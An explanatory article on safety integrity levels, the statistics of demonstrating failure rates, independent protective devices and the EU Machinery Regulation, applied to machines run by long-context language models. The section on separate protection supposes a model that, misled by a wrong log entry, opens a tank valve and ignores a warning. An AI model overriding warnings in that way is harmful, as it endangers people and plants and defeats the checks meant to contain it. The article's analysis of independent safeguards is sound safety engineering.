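A safety function prevents or reduces a danger, for example by closing a valve before a tank overflows. IEC 61508, the main international standard for electronic safety systems, grades these functions by safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. For a function that works continuously or that a plant needs more than once a year, the level depends on the rate of dangerous failures. Even SIL 1, the lowest level, requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years.

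A simple calculation shows how much testing it takes to demonstrate such a rate. Suppose a machine fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without a failure is

e^(−λT)

If the machine has run for T hours without failing, we can rule out with 95% confidence any rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The limit is where e^(−λT) = 0.05, which gives λT = 3.0, or

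λ = 3/T

Under the statistical rule of three, a machine that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 3 in 1,000 per hour. That rate is 300 times the SIL 1 limit and amounts to about one failure every two weeks of continuous operation.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Chance of failing when needed, if rarely needed | Failure-free hours to show the hourly limit |
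|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1% to 10% | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% to 1% | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.01% to 0.1% | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 0.001% to 0.01% | 300 million (34,000 years) |

A similar rule applies to separate trials. The robot with a readable record scooped beans correctly in all 30 trials, but its failure rate could still be nearly 10%. Two successful drives on Mars rule out only failure rates above 78%, so the case for trusting the route rested on the simulation and the engineers' review.

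A fleet can collect hours faster, since a thousand robots would need only 300 hours each to reach 300,000. Simulation can add more if it is realistic. But the hours have to resemble actual use. This is a particular problem for a model with a long context, because a thousand one-hour tests reveal little about the eighth hour of a shift, when the context is nearly full and the harness may have summarized it several times. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts whenever the developer changes the model or how the harness manages its context.

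Engineers estimate the failure rate of a simple safety device from data on its parts, rather than by testing it for 34,000 years. The standard also sets requirements for how they design, review and test the software. This approach works when the logic is short enough to examine in full, but it is much harder to apply to a network with billions of weights whose behavior also depends on a million tokens of input.

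### Keeping protection separate

Engineers try to make sure that a failure of the main controller can't cause an accident on its own. Suppose the controller lets a tank get too full once every ten years, and a separate device closes the inlet valve when this happens. If the device fails one time in a hundred, the tank overflows once every 1,000 years.

This calculation works only if the two fail independently. Suppose one in ten of the controller's errors also disables the protective device. The chance that the device fails when the plant needs it is then

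0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

The tank now overflows about once every 92 years, nearly 11 times as often. This could happen if the same language model controls the filling and decides when to stop, because one wrong log entry, for example that the tank is empty for cleaning, could lead the model to open the valve and ignore the warning. A second copy of the model that reads the same log isn't independent either.

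A separate device that stops a tank from overfilling should have its own level sensor, fixed logic and valve. It needs almost no memory. Closing the valve when the tank is 90% full requires only the current level, and even reacting to how fast the level is rising requires only a few recent readings. A longer context therefore offers little to this device, which is the part of the system that has to be most reliable.

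A longer context window can still make the whole system safer. If the planner lets the tank get too full once every 20 years instead of once every ten, and the protective device stays independent, overflows become half as common. Plant owners would rely on the model to make dangerous situations rarer and on the separate device to limit the damage when the model is wrong.

### The European rules from 2027

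Some of these principles are law in the European Union. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from January 20, 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. It covers industrial robots and many other machines, but generally not cars and trucks, which have their own approval rules.

The regulation requires manufacturers to design control systems so that faults and errors in their logic don't lead to hazardous situations. Nothing may prevent a machine from stopping once someone has given the stop command. If a machine's behavior can evolve on its own, the control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space. Safety software in such a machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year. A manufacturer shouldn't rely on a model's context for this record, since compaction deletes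 the original text.

The European Union requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". The preamble excludes software that can't learn or evolve. It isn't clear whether a language model is covered, because its weights usually stay fixed during use but its behavior can change in response to examples and past failures in its context. The cautious reading is that the behavior of a model with a long context does evolve.

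The EU's detailed rules for AI in machinery are still to come. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a law that took effect on July 27, 2026 moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the EU's AI Act to the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until August 2, 2028 to add them. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says this change was long contentious. A company that starts selling an AI-controlled machine in early 2027 will have to meet the general safety requirements, but the AI-specific ones may not exist yet.
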